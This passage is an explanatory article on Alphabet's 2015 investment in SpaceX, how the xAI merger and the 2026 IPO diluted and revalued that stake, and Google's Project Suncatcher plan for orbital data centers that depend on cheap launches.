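# Alphabet's Stake in SpaceX and the Google–SpaceX Talks on Launching Orbital Data Centers

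## Who are the parties, and what is an orbital data center?

Alphabet is the American holding company that owns Google. Google makes the Gemini AI models and designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Most other AI developers run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia makes most of them. Through its subsidiary Google LLC, Alphabet also owns part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Google paid $900 million for its shares in 2015, four years before SpaceX began launching satellites for its Starlink internet service.

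By May 2026, Google and SpaceX were discussing whether SpaceX rockets should carry satellites for Google's plan to run AI chips in orbit. SpaceX had its own plan to do the same, and it had become an AI developer by absorbing xAI, Musk's AI company. Alphabet therefore owned part of a competitor that it might also hire.

### SpaceX and its merger with xAI

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002. Its main rocket, the Falcon 9, has a first stage that lands after launch and flies again, in one case 34 times. SpaceX has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit worldwide in every year since 2023, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anyone who wants to launch a large number of satellites, including SpaceX's rivals, has to consider using SpaceX. SpaceX's plans for computing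 in orbit depend on Starship, a much bigger rocket that had made 12 test flights by May 2026 and that SpaceX expected to start delivering payloads later that year.

Most of SpaceX's revenue comes from Starlink, which had about 10.3 million subscribers and 9,600 satellites at the end of March 2026. The prospectus divides the business into three segments, and the 2025 figures for the AI segment include xAI's results from before the merger.

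| Segment | Main business | 2025 revenue | 2025 operating result | 2025 capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | Rocket launches, Starship development | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity | Starlink | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI | Grok, X, data centers | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

The AI segment lost more than Starlink earned, and SpaceX spent more on building it up than on rockets and Starlink combined. It consists of the Grok models, the social network X (formerly Twitter), and two data center complexes, Colossus and Colossus II, in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Together, the two complexes draw about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX uses part of that capacity to train Grok and rents part of it to other AI developers. Anthropic became a customer in May 2026. Google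 followed with a compute contract that SpaceX disclosed on 5 June. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reported the disclosure, and the figure in its headline is in Singapore dollars.

xAI had existed only since 2023 when it became part of SpaceX on 2 February 2026. The merger was all-stock, meaning that SpaceX paid in its own shares and not in cash: xAI's owners received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the valuations behind that exchange as $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributed the same two figures to people familiar with the matter.

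Neither figure is a market price. Both companies were private and Musk controlled both, so independent parties did not negotiate the terms. For a SpaceX shareholder, the ratio matters more than either figure. At four to one, xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company, and existing SpaceX shareholders, including Google, kept about four-fifths of their former percentage.

In a memo on SpaceX's website, Musk gave computing in orbit as the reason for the merger. He argued that AI depends on large data centers on the ground, which need enormous amounts of power and cooling. In a passage that Telecompetitor quoted, he said satellites could supply the computing instead, "with little operating or maintenance costs".

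### What an orbital data center is

An orbital data center is a group of solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips and communicate with each other and with the ground. Solar panels power the chips, which turn nearly all of that power into heat, and radiators shed the heat into space. A question to a chatbot would travel up by radio or laser, and a satellite would compute the answer and send it back down.

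The idea of an orbital data center grew out of long-standing proposals to collect solar energy in space and beam it to Earth. The beaming has always been the hard part. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, proposes using the energy in orbit, where the panels collect it, so that only data has to be sent to Earth.

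Designs differ in size and layout, but the favored orbit is the same. Google's engineers chose a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, and *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026), an academic design study, uses one too. A satellite in this orbit follows the line between day and night around the Earth, and the plane of its orbit turns once a year to keep pace with the Sun, so its panels are in sunlight almost all the time. SpaceX also plans to use sun-synchronous orbits.

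The main attraction of orbit is near-constant sunlight. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a solar panel there can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at a middle latitude on Earth; SpaceX claims more than five times as much per unit of area. A satellite also needs no land, cooling water or connection to the electricity grid, and the grid connection is the pressing problem for many data center builders. According to SpaceX's prospectus, US electricity generation grew by 0.1% a year between 2008 and 2023 and has grown by less than 3% a year since, while demand from data centers is climbing.

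SpaceX's record weakens that last argument a little. It had the first part of Colossus running in 122 days, inside an existing factory, and it relies heavily on natural gas turbines to power its data centers. A company with enough money can evidently get around the grid for a while. The case for orbit is stronger at the scale SpaceX and Google imagine for the 2030s than for the next data center either company needs.

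The first obstacle is the cost of launch. SpaceX says it aims to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it estimates would require thousands of launches and about a million metric tons of satellites annually. That yearly mass is about 135 times the roughly 7,400 tons the company had put into orbit in total from its founding to March 2026. Smaller systems need far less mass, but their chips, panels and radiators still have to be launched.

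Cooling chips is difficult in orbit, even though space is cold, because there is no surrounding air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, which takes large surfaces that add weight. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a satellite that Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications operates. Heat and available energy limited how much computing the satellite could do more than the processor's rated speed did. When it ran a model that handles images and text in orbit, overheating interrupted the work, and the software had to be able to save its progress and resume.

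Radiation flips bits in memory, which corrupts calculations, and over time it permanently damages circuits. Radiation-hardened chips exist but are generations behind commercial ones. Another remedy is to run three copies of a system and take the majority answer, but The Next Web pointed out that this triples the hardware.

Repairs and upgrades are also harder in orbit. Technicians in an ordinary data center replace failed parts and swap in newer chips every few years, but in orbit either job takes another launch or a robotic servicing mission. Musk promised in his memo that maintenance would cost little. SpaceX contradicted this in its prospectus, warning that the equipment "will not be easily repaired or upgraded", that a failed component could mean a permanent loss of capacity, and that the satellites would wear out sooner than the computers inside them. Companies write risk warnings to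 protect themselves, so these lean pessimistic, but the memo was a sales pitch and the warnings match what outside engineers expect. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Scientific American that elaborate cooling systems can fail in more ways and that bigger satellites are bigger targets for collisions.

Nobody had built an orbital data center when SpaceX filed its prospectus, but some of the component technologies had worked in space. A European satellite had used AI to discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest to the ground, and ordinary commercial computers had run on the International Space Station. Li and colleagues reviewed these efforts and concluded that they do not show that large orbital data centers are practical. SpaceX expects to begin deploying its AI satellites as early as 2028.

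### Shares, votes and dilution

Alphabet's stake in SpaceX was 6.1% of the company's shares, according to a regulatory filing cited in the Wall Street Journal's story on the launch talks. The Greek newspaper To Vima carried the story.

When a company issues new shares to other people, existing holders keep the same number of shares but own a smaller percentage of the company. This is called dilution. On the valuations above, someone who owned 10% of SpaceX before the xAI merger owned about 8% of the combined company afterwards. Dilution does not in itself make the holder poorer, because the company receives something for the new shares. In this case, the holder lost out only if xAI was worth less than a fifth of the combined company.

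A stock split does not change any shareholder's percentage stake. SpaceX split its stock five-for-one on 4 May 2026, so earlier share counts must be multiplied by five to be comparable with later ones.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange and have a daily price. SpaceX confirmed that it was selling 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in all (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Fortune (2026) calculated that this price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. Because the shares were new, the IPO slightly diluted existing holders again. The holder whose stake fell from 10% to 8% in the merger would have had about 7.7% after the offering.

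A lockup usually bars existing shareholders from selling for a set period after the IPO, even though their shares now have a market price. This prevents early investors from flooding the market with shares.

SpaceX has two main classes of shares. Class A shares, which it sold in the IPO, have one vote each. Class B shares have ten, and their holders as a group also elect a majority of the board. Musk holds nearly all the Class B shares. He had 85.1% of the votes when the prospectus became public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*.

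With two classes of shares, a shareholder's percentage of the votes can differ from their percentage of the company. If a company has 50 Class A shares with one vote each and 50 Class B shares with ten votes each, someone with six Class A shares owns 6% of the company but has about 1% of the 550 votes.

### Timeline

- 2015: Google invests $900 million in SpaceX.
- November 2025: Google announces Project Suncatcher, its research project on orbital data centers.
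- 2 February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- April 2026: Google's 6.1% stake becomes public through a regulatory filing.
- 12 May 2026: The Wall Street Journal reports the launch talks between Google and SpaceX.
- 20 May 2026: SpaceX makes its prospectus public, having filed it confidentially on 1 April.
- 5 June 2026: SpaceX discloses the compute contract with Google.
- 12 June 2026: SpaceX shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

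## Why did Google invest in SpaceX in 2015, and what did it get?

Google invested $900 million in SpaceX on 20 January 2015. Press reports at the time gave satellite internet as the reason. Musk had just announced a plan for about 4,000 internet satellites, and Google's own satellite project had stalled. Google got about 7.5% of the company, and one of its executives joined the board.

### The round and its price

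Google invested as part of a $1 billion funding round in which the American asset manager Fidelity was the only other new investor. Existing shareholders included the investment firms Founders Fund and Valor Equity Partners. SpaceX announced that Google and Fidelity would together own "just under 10%" of the company, but not how they had split the round. In its annual report (*Form 10-K*), filed that February, Google listed its part as $900 million, which leaves about $100 million for Fidelity.

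The investment was large by the standards of Google's minority holdings. Google's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2015), shows that it spent $1,074 million in the first quarter on stakes in companies without publicly traded shares, up from $168 million a year earlier. SpaceX accounted for more than four-fifths of the 2015 total. But the investment was only about 1.4% of the $64.4 billion in cash and securities that Google held at the start of the year.

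Reports disagreed about the valuation of SpaceX that the price implied. Associated Press' *Google, Fidelity fuel Elon Musk's SpaceX with $1B investment* (2015) put it at about $10 billion, while Business Insider India's *SpaceX Is Now Worth More Than Dropbox, Snapchat, Or Airbnb* (2015) relayed a Wall Street Journal figure of $12 billion. The round raised $1 billion, so at most half of the roughly $2 billion gap could come from one figure including the new money and the other excluding it.

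The $10 billion figure seems to have started as a minimum. The Information's *Google Nears Major Investment in SpaceX to Bolster Satellites* (2015), which broke the story a day before the announcement, reported that Google had agreed to a valuation "north of $10 billion". Paying $1 billion for just under 10% also implies a valuation slightly above $10 billion. The $12 billion figure follows from the Journal's report that Google's $900 million had bought 7.5%.

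Share prices support the higher figure. SpaceX sold this batch of shares, its Series G, at $77.46 each, and the next batch, in 2017, at $135. De Selding's *Latest funding round values SpaceX at $21.2 billion, up 76% since 2015* reports that the 2017 round raised $351 million. At $135 a share, a $21.2 billion company has about 157 million shares, and the 2017 round created 2.6 million of them. If the other 154 million already existed in January 2015, SpaceX was worth about $12 billion at the price Google paid.

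The true figure may be a little lower, because SpaceX probably issued some shares to employees between the two rounds. But the 2015 value would have been $10 billion only if SpaceX had issued about 25 million shares in that time, increasing the total by a fifth.

SpaceX's figure of "just under 10%" is higher than the 8.3% that $1 billion would buy of a $12 billion company. SpaceX may have counted only shares already issued, whereas valuations of private companies usually also include employees' stock options. Neither company explained the difference.

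### Satellite internet and Google's other projects

SpaceX said it would spend the money on "space transport, reusability, and satellite manufacturing", and Google used the same words in its annual report. In a separate press statement, Google mentioned SpaceX's new launch technology and imaging satellites, which it said could help people access important information. Neither company mentioned internet access in these statements.

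People familiar with the talks told The Information that Google's investment was meant to support satellites that would beam cheap internet to people who had none. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal much the same, and IEEE Spectrum's *SpaceX Raises $1 Billion from Google and Fidelity for Satellite Internet Project* quoted that person.

These sources were anonymous, and the two outlets may have spoken to the same people, but the timing and the official wording are consistent with their account. Berger, the editor of the trade publication SpaceNews, pointed out that Musk had announced his satellite plan and a Seattle factory to build the satellites on 16 January, four days before the deal. SpaceX had until then built rockets and spacecraft, so the "satellite manufacturing" in the official wording was a new business, which SpaceX entered to build the internet network it later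 named Starlink.

Google had a commercial reason to care about internet access because, as the Associated Press noted, it earns more from search and advertising when more people are online. It had already tried to build its own satellite network. *Google, Fidelity make $1 billion bet on Elon Musk’s SpaceX* (Smith, 2015) reports that Google had hired Greg Wyler to lead an in-house project, which stalled in 2014, the year he left.

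Wyler's next company, OneWeb, planned a network of 648 satellites and had raised money from Virgin Group and Qualcomm less than a week before Google's deal with SpaceX. Google was therefore backing a rival of its former project leader. Unlike SpaceX, OneWeb held rights to the radio spectrum it needed, but SpaceX could launch its satellites on its own rockets.

Satellites were one of several ways Google was trying to expand internet access. Project Loon aimed to provide it from high-altitude balloons, and in 2014 Google bought Titan Aerospace, a maker of solar-powered drones, partly for the same purpose. That year it also paid $478 million for Skybox Imaging, a satellite company. Google expected to use Skybox mainly to keep Google Maps up to date and, over time, to improve internet access. This purchase probably explains why Google talked about imaging satellites when it invested in SpaceX.

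Google gave up most of these projects but kept a stake in SpaceX. It had ended the drone work by early 2017, and it sold the Skybox business to the satellite company Planet Labs the same year. Alphabet closed Loon in 2021.

Google bought shares in SpaceX as a whole. Forrester (2015) wrote in *Google puts $1bn into SpaceX* that most of the market had expected it to invest in the satellite project. If Musk had set up the satellite network as a separate company and Google had invested only in that, Google would probably own part of Starlink today and none of the rocket business or xAI.

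No statement or report from 2015 gives AI or computing in orbit as a reason for the investment. Musk's planned satellites were to carry data between users and the internet, whereas an orbital data center would process it. SpaceX had no AI business, and Google didn't announce Project Suncatcher until nearly eleven years after the investment. Google was already interested in AI in 2015, having bought DeepMind the year before. Luke Nosek, a SpaceX director, had been on DeepMind's board before that purchase, but that doesn't show why Google wanted SpaceX shares.

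### Shares, a board seat and the right to sell

Google's shares were convertible preferred stock, a common form of investment in private companies. Google could exchange them for ordinary shares, and could vote as if it already had. If someone bought SpaceX or it closed down, Google could either get back $77.46 a share before ordinary shareholders were paid or take whatever ordinary shares would bring. This gave it some protection if SpaceX did badly, though investors in later rounds would be paid before Google. SpaceX's IPO in June 2026 automatically converted the preferred stock into ordinary shares, ending that protection.

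At $77.46 each, $900 million buys about 11.6 million preferred shares. After SpaceX's stock splits, each converted into 50 ordinary shares, for a total of about 581 million. Alphabet held 551.2 million at the end of June 2026, according to a Reuters analysis carried by CTV News. The 2015 purchase is therefore large enough to account for the whole later stake, which is about 5% smaller. Google may have sold the difference, but this is hard to check because Alphabet does not name its individual private holdings in its financial filings (Ludlow, 2025, *Alphabet poised for another paper gain as SpaceX valuation jumps*).

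The investment came with a seat on SpaceX's board. Donald Harrison, who ran Google's acquisitions and investments department, took the seat in February 2015 and still held it at the time of the IPO.

Google also has rights under an Investors' Rights Agreement dated 4 August 2020, whose other parties include Musk's entities, Valor and the venture capital firm DFJ Growth. SpaceX began selling shares in a new funding round that same day (Bachman, 2020, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX gets a stratospheric valuation in its latest funding*). Private companies often renew such agreements when new investors come in. The agreement is titled "amended and restated", so an earlier version existed, and Google probably had similar rights before 2020.

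The rights that SpaceX has disclosed under this agreement concern the sale of shares. In the United States, an investor who bought shares privately cannot freely resell them to the public unless the company registers them with the SEC or an exemption applies. The agreement obliges SpaceX to register them in two situations:

- **On demand.** From six months after the IPO registration took effect, which means from December 2026, holders of a majority of the covered shares can require SpaceX to file a registration within 60 days. The planned sale has to be worth more than $250 million after selling costs.
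- **Alongside SpaceX.** If SpaceX registers shares to sell for cash, it generally has to notify the other holders and include the shares they want to sell. It can cut back the number in some circumstances.

SpaceX pays the cost of registration, except for the underwriters' discounts and commissions. Google probably could not demand registration on its own. In May 2026, Valor had about 503 million Class A shares and Musk about 849 million, so Google's 551 million would fall well short of a majority if the agreement covers most of their shares.

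These rights make it easier for Google to turn its stake into cash. They don't affect what SpaceX launches or what it charges. Neither company announced cheaper launches, reserved space on rockets or exclusive use of the satellite network as part of the 2015 deal.

### Business between the companies before 2026

The main agreement the two companies announced in the following decade was for SpaceX to place Starlink ground stations at Google's data centers, beginning with one in New Albany, Ohio. Google's cloud computing division and SpaceX announced it on 13 May 2021.

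A ground station links the satellites to the internet. When a customer in a remote place sends data, a satellite relays it to a station, which forwards it over cables. From a station at a Google data center, the data can go straight into Google's cloud or travel onward over Google's private fiber network. The companies aimed the service at businesses and public bodies with sites where ordinary connections are poor.

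Six years after investing, Google was supplying sites, cabling and computing to the kind of network that had drawn it to SpaceX. It probably did not need its stake to get this business. In October 2020, seven months before Google's deal, Microsoft announced that it would connect its cloud to Starlink, and it was not a known SpaceX shareholder. SpaceX had good reasons to work with any large cloud company, because its business customers needed to reach their data.

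The companies have published little about how much they have paid each other. Before the IPO, SpaceX's board had to decide whether Harrison counted as an independent director under stock exchange rules, and it considered his employer's business with SpaceX. It found that payments in each of the previous three financial years had stayed within the permitted limit, which is the greater of $200,000 and 5% of revenue. Five percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of about $18.7 billion is more than $900 million, so the finding rules out only very large payments from Google to SpaceX.

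SpaceX also had to list transactions since January 2023 in which its directors or largest shareholders had a material interest. It listed dealings with Tesla, The Boring Company and Valor, but none with Google. This suggests business with Google was modest in those years, although SpaceX could leave out ordinary contracts with Harrison's employer if he had no material interest in them himself.

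## How large is the stake, and what is it worth?

Alphabet owned about 4.2% of SpaceX in the autumn of 2026. At the closing price on 28 October, that stake was worth $80.6 billion. Both figures are well below the 6.1% and roughly $100 billion in the May reports on the launch talks. The 6.1% was correct for the end of 2025, but SpaceX had since issued many shares to xAI's owners. The $100 billion was an estimate made before SpaceX had a market price.

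### The 6.1% in the Alaska filing

The 6.1% comes from a report that SpaceX filed with the state of Alaska on 11 April 2026. Alaska requires companies to name every holder of 5% or more, and SpaceX named only Musk, with roughly 40%, and Google LLC, with 6.11% at the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *Alphabet poised for $100 billion windfall on SpaceX investment* publicized the figure a few days later. SpaceX files this report every two years, and this one was about three months late.

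In Alaska in 2020, SpaceX first named its largest shareholders, with Google at 7.64%, Musk at 47.11% and Founders Fund at 7.77%. Google's figure was slightly higher than the 7.5% it had reportedly bought in 2015, even though SpaceX had sold new shares in between. The 2015 figure probably counts employees' stock options in the total number of shares, while the Alaska figure probably counts only issued shares.

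Google's percentage stake fell by a fifth between 2020 and the end of 2025. Dilution explains most of the fall, but Google may also have sold some shares. Musk's percentage fell by only about 15% over that period. Google's later holding also seems to be missing 5% of the shares it bought in 2015. If Google sold those shares and dilution cut its percentage by 15%, it would have ended up with about 6.2%, close to the reported figure. This is weak evidence of a sale, because Musk's holding may have changed for other reasons and Bloomberg rounded his 2025 percentage.

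### Dilution by the xAI merger and the IPO

The Alaska figure describes SpaceX a month before it absorbed xAI. On the merger valuations, existing shareholders kept four-fifths of their former percentage, which left Google with:

6.11% × 1.00 / 1.25 = 4.9%

Bloomberg made the same correction in April and arrived at roughly 5%. Almost four weeks later, the stories about the launch talks used 6.1% again.

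Share counts provide a check that doesn't depend on a valuation. Alphabet held 551.2 million SpaceX shares on 30 June. According to the prospectus, SpaceX had 12.54 billion shares of both classes on 1 May, after adjusting for the stock split and the conversion of preferred stock. That puts Alphabet's stake at 4.4%, noticeably less than 4.9%.

The gap comes from 1.30 billion restricted Class B shares that SpaceX has issued to Musk. He can already vote them, but he keeps them only if he and the company meet performance and other conditions. Excluding those shares, SpaceX had 11.23 billion shares and Google's stake was 4.9%, matching the figure implied by the merger valuations.

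If Google's 551.2 million shares were 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, the company had about 9.02 billion shares then. Adding a quarter for the shares that went to xAI's owners gives 11.28 billion, which is within half a percent of the actual count excluding Musk's restricted shares. The match suggests that Google neither bought nor sold many shares between December and June.

The restricted shares belong in any count of votes, but they matter less for Google's claim on SpaceX's value because Musk may never earn them. The percentages below include them because market valuations of SpaceX usually do.

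The IPO diluted Google's stake a little further. SpaceX first offered 555.6 million shares, and the banks that sold them used their option to take 83.3 million more. These 638.9 million new shares brought SpaceX's total to about 13.17 billion. By 28 July the total was 13.18 billion.

| Date | Shares counted | SpaceX total | Google's percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | As filed in Alaska | About 9.02 billion (implied) | 6.1% |
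| 1 May 2026 | Without Musk's restricted shares | 11.23 billion | 4.9% |
| 1 May 2026 | All | 12.54 billion | 4.4% |
| 28 July 2026 | All | 13.18 billion | 4.2% |

The merger and the IPO both reduced Google's percentage stake in SpaceX. SpaceX received about $86 billion in cash for the new shares in the IPO, and it received xAI in the merger. Through the merger, Google in effect exchanged a fifth of its interest in rockets and Starlink for an interest in a company that competes with Gemini.

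### Google's absence from the list of large shareholders

SpaceX's prospectus lists only Musk as known to own more than 5% of any class of its voting shares. Google's 551.2 million shares would have been about 8.0% of the Class A shares before the IPO and 7.4% afterwards, so it seems Google should have been listed too.

The table's footnotes don't explain why Google was left out. Google's shares aren't listed under its executive, Donald Harrison, either. SpaceX attributed Valor's shares to Antonio Gracias, the director who runs Valor, but listed Harrison with less than 1%.

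SpaceX may have calculated each holding as a percentage of all its shares, not of one class. Google had 4.4% on that basis, below the 5% threshold. The treatment of Valor fits this explanation. Valor had 7.3% of Class A but only 4.0% of all shares, and the table lists Gracias only as a director but Musk as both a director and a 5% shareholder. But SpaceX may have seen no need to list Gracias twice, so this explanation remains a guess.

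The prospectus identifies Google as a party to the Investors' Rights Agreement, but its shareholder table does not give the size of Google's stake. The 5% threshold also matters after the IPO, because SpaceX's new policy requires its audit committee to review large transactions with anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its common stock.

### Where the $100 billion came from

Before the IPO, any estimate of the stake's value was a percentage multiplied by a guess at what SpaceX would be worth. Bloomberg multiplied its corrected 5% by $2 trillion, a valuation SpaceX hoped to exceed, and got $100 billion. With the uncorrected 6.11%, the same valuation gives $122 billion.

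The outdated 6.1% figure also gives roughly $100 billion when applied to a lower valuation. Benzinga's *Alphabet's $112 Billion Quarterly Profit Looked Like an AI and Search Victory* (2026) put SpaceX's IPO valuation at $1.75 trillion, and 6.1% of that is $107 billion. The similarity to Bloomberg's estimate doesn't confirm either result, because each combines one reasonable input with one that is too high (the valuation in Bloomberg's estimate and the percentage in this one).

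At the IPO price of $135 a share, Alphabet's stake in SpaceX was worth $74.4 billion. SpaceX as a whole was worth $1.78 trillion at that price, according to PitchBook (2026), a company that collects data on private investments. Fortune's figure is $1.77 trillion, probably because it leaves out the extra shares that the banks took.

Alphabet's stake was worth more than $100 billion for a while. It passed that value at a share price of about $181, and SpaceX closed at $192.50 on its second day of trading. The price then fell almost as quickly as it had risen.

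| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of Alphabet's shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June (IPO price) | $135.00 | $74.4 billion |
| 16 June (record close) | $211.39 | $116.5 billion |
| 30 June | $170.86 | $94.2 billion |
| 5 August | About $110 | About $60 billion |
| 12 August | $146.15 | $80.6 billion |
| 30 September | $150.86 | $83.7 billion |
| 28 October | $145.23 | $80.6 billion |

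The values up to 12 August assume 551.2 million shares, and the later ones 555.0 million. The price for 5 August is an estimate based on a mid-August Reuters story, carried by CTV News, that reported a 30% rise in the shares since that date. SpaceX was then trading well below its IPO price. The story valued Alphabet's holding at $81.8 billion on 12 August, but its share count and price multiply to $80.6 billion.

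Google paid about $1.55 a share in 2015, adjusted for stock splits, so even at the October price its shares had gained roughly 47% a year for almost twelve years.

Alphabet might get less than $80.6 billion if it sold its stake. A share price reflects trades in relatively small numbers of shares, and Alphabet's holding was 87% as large as the entire IPO, so selling it quickly would probably push the price down. Alphabet would also owe tax on nearly all the proceeds, because it paid so little for the shares.

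### Why July reports gave 6% again

Alphabet's SpaceX stock was worth $94.1 billion on 30 June 2026, or about 4.2% of SpaceX's value of about $2.25 trillion at that day's price. Tolomia (2026) reported the same dollar figure in Quartz in late July, after Alphabet published its second-quarter results, but described it as "representing a roughly 6% stake".

The mistake was probably to divide the stake's June value by SpaceX's market value in late July, when the share price was much lower. For $94.1 billion to be 6% of the company, SpaceX would have to be worth $1.57 trillion, or about $119 a share. That price is plausible for late July, since the shares were at about $110 on 5 August. The 6% may instead have been the old Alaska figure, which the new dollar amount appeared to confirm.

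Either way, Alphabet had not bought enough shares to return to a 6% stake. At the end of June, that would have required about 240 million more shares, costing some $41 billion.

### How SpaceX's share price moves Alphabet's profit

US accounting rules require companies to revalue most minority shareholdings and report the change as profit or loss, even if they sell nothing. They value shares in listed companies at the market price at the end of each quarter. Shares in a private company have no market price, so Alphabet carries them at cost until someone buys or sells the same or similar shares, and then adjusts their value to match the price of that sale. The value of a private holding can therefore stay the same for months and then jump.

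One such jump came in early 2025. A sale of existing SpaceX shares in late 2024 had valued the company at about $350 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Alphabet then disclosed an $8 billion gain on a private company, which observers widely understood to be SpaceX. The gain helped lift Alphabet's quarterly net income above Wall Street's expectations.

Alphabet (2026) reported a $99.0 billion gain on its shareholdings in the second quarter of 2026. After interest and other items, this left $98.0 billion of "other income". Net income almost quadrupled to $112.1 billion. According to *Alphabet Just Revealed a $94 Billion Stake in SpaceX*, a Motley Fool article reposted by Webull, Alphabet attributed the gain mainly to SpaceX and a private company, reportedly Anthropic.

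SpaceX probably supplied only about a third of Alphabet's $98 billion gain, though some headlines implied that it supplied most of it, such as the Associated Press's *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* (Ortutay, 2026).

Alphabet divided its unrealized gains into $21.4 billion on listed and other shares and $77.4 billion on private holdings. SpaceX went public during the quarter, so it probably contributed to both amounts. The rise from the IPO price to $170.86 added $19.8 billion to the value of Alphabet's stake, which accounts for nearly all of the gain on listed shares.

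The rest of SpaceX's contribution depends on how Alphabet valued the stake at the end of March, which it did not publish. If it used the $1 trillion merger valuation, the stake was valued at about $60 billion and the IPO price added another $14 billion, bringing SpaceX's total to about $34 billion of the $99.0 billion. The total would be larger if Alphabet was still using an older, lower valuation. Most of the remaining gain presumably came from Anthropic.

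In the third quarter, Alphabet reported a net loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, compared with a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. Its results release didn't mention SpaceX, but on the earnings call its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the negative other income was "due primarily to unrealized loss from our investment in SpaceX". *Alphabet’s SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes her and explains how the loss affected profit. Operating income rose 30%, but net income fell 24%.

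SpaceX's shares fell by exactly $20 in that quarter, which reduced the value of the shares Alphabet had held in June by about $11.0 billion. That is more than the whole net loss, so Alphabet's other shareholdings must have gained a combined $2.4 billion or so.

Because Alphabet holds 555 million shares, every $1 change in SpaceX's share price changes Alphabet's pre-tax profit by $555 million. If the price had stayed at its 28 October level until the end of the year, Alphabet would have reported another loss of about $3.1 billion.

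None of these gains or losses moved cash into or out of Alphabet, which was spending heavily on data centers. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported third-quarter capital spending of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, meaning the business brought in less cash than it spent on operations and equipment. Alphabet had issued $51.8 billion of bonds in the first half of the year.

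Alphabet would have to sell SpaceX shares to spend its gains. Ehsan noted that the third-quarter loss reduced Alphabet's tax charge by $1.9 billion, or about 22% of the loss. At that rate, selling the whole stake at the October price would leave about $63 billion after tax. This is a little less than a third of the $195 billion to $205 billion that Alphabet planned in July to spend on capital projects in 2026.

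### Lockups and the third-quarter share count

Alphabet could have sold almost none of its SpaceX stake in June. It reported that $80.0 billion of the shares were under short-term restrictions on selling and another $14.1 billion were under restrictions that last through the third quarter of 2027. Together, these amounts cover practically all of the stake, which *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares* (Dina, 2026) described as mostly locked up. At the end-of-June price, any unrestricted shares were worth at most about $0.1 billion.

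The longer restriction covers about 83 million shares, or 15% of the stake. Alphabet did not give an end date for the short-term restrictions on the other 85%. SpaceX's first lockup expired in early August, according to a market strategist quoted by CTV News. Investors had feared that early shareholders would then sell in large numbers, but the share price rose. Alphabet has not disclosed whether that expiry freed any of its shares.

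If it did, Alphabet did not use the opportunity to reduce its overall holding before the end of September. Large investors in the United States must report their listed shareholdings every quarter, and Alphabet filed its third-quarter report on 6 November. A Chinese summary, 金融界's *Alphabet Q3持仓出炉* (2026), gives 555.04 million SpaceX shares, worth $83.7 billion, which is 3.85 million shares more than in June. The reports show only what an investor holds at the end of each quarter, so Alphabet could have sold some shares and bought others in between.

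SpaceX made up 94.8% of the value of the holdings in that report. The next largest, a stake in the exchange operator CME Group, was worth $913 million. The report leaves out private companies such as Anthropic, so that percentage overstates SpaceX's share of Alphabet's total investments.

金融界 did not explain the extra shares. Alphabet may have bought them on the market or received them through Cursor, an AI coding company in which Google also held a stake. If SpaceX acquired Cursor by issuing shares, as it had acquired xAI, Google would have received some of them in exchange for its Cursor stake. Alphabet has not confirmed either explanation. The extra shares were worth about $580 million at the end-of-September price, or 0.7% of Alphabet's SpaceX stake.

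## What does Google want to put in orbit, and why does the price of launch matter?

Google wants to build an orbital data center from small satellites that carry its TPU chips, fly close together and exchange data by laser. It announced the plan, Project Suncatcher, on 4 November 2025 in *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute*. In the accompanying paper, its engineers estimate that launch would stop being prohibitively expensive at about $200 per kilogram. Launching on a Falcon 9 costs about 16 times as much per kilogram. They think the price could fall far enough by about 2035, but only if a rocket as big as Starship flies some 180 times a year.

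### Satellites, lasers and radiators

The satellites would fly about 650 kilometers up, in a dawn-dusk orbit that keeps their solar panels in sunlight, so they would need little battery capacity. Rockets can also reach this altitude more cheaply than higher ones. However, the satellites would stay above places where it is early morning or evening, so signals to some users would have to travel further.

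Google prefers many satellites that each launch in one piece. Other designers have proposed single structures too big for any rocket, which people or robots would have to assemble in orbit. Splitting a data center among satellites makes communication harder, because thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange results. Each TPU in Google's data centers has links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a link between two satellites would have to carry about 10,000 gigabits a second. Starlink's laser links carry about 100.

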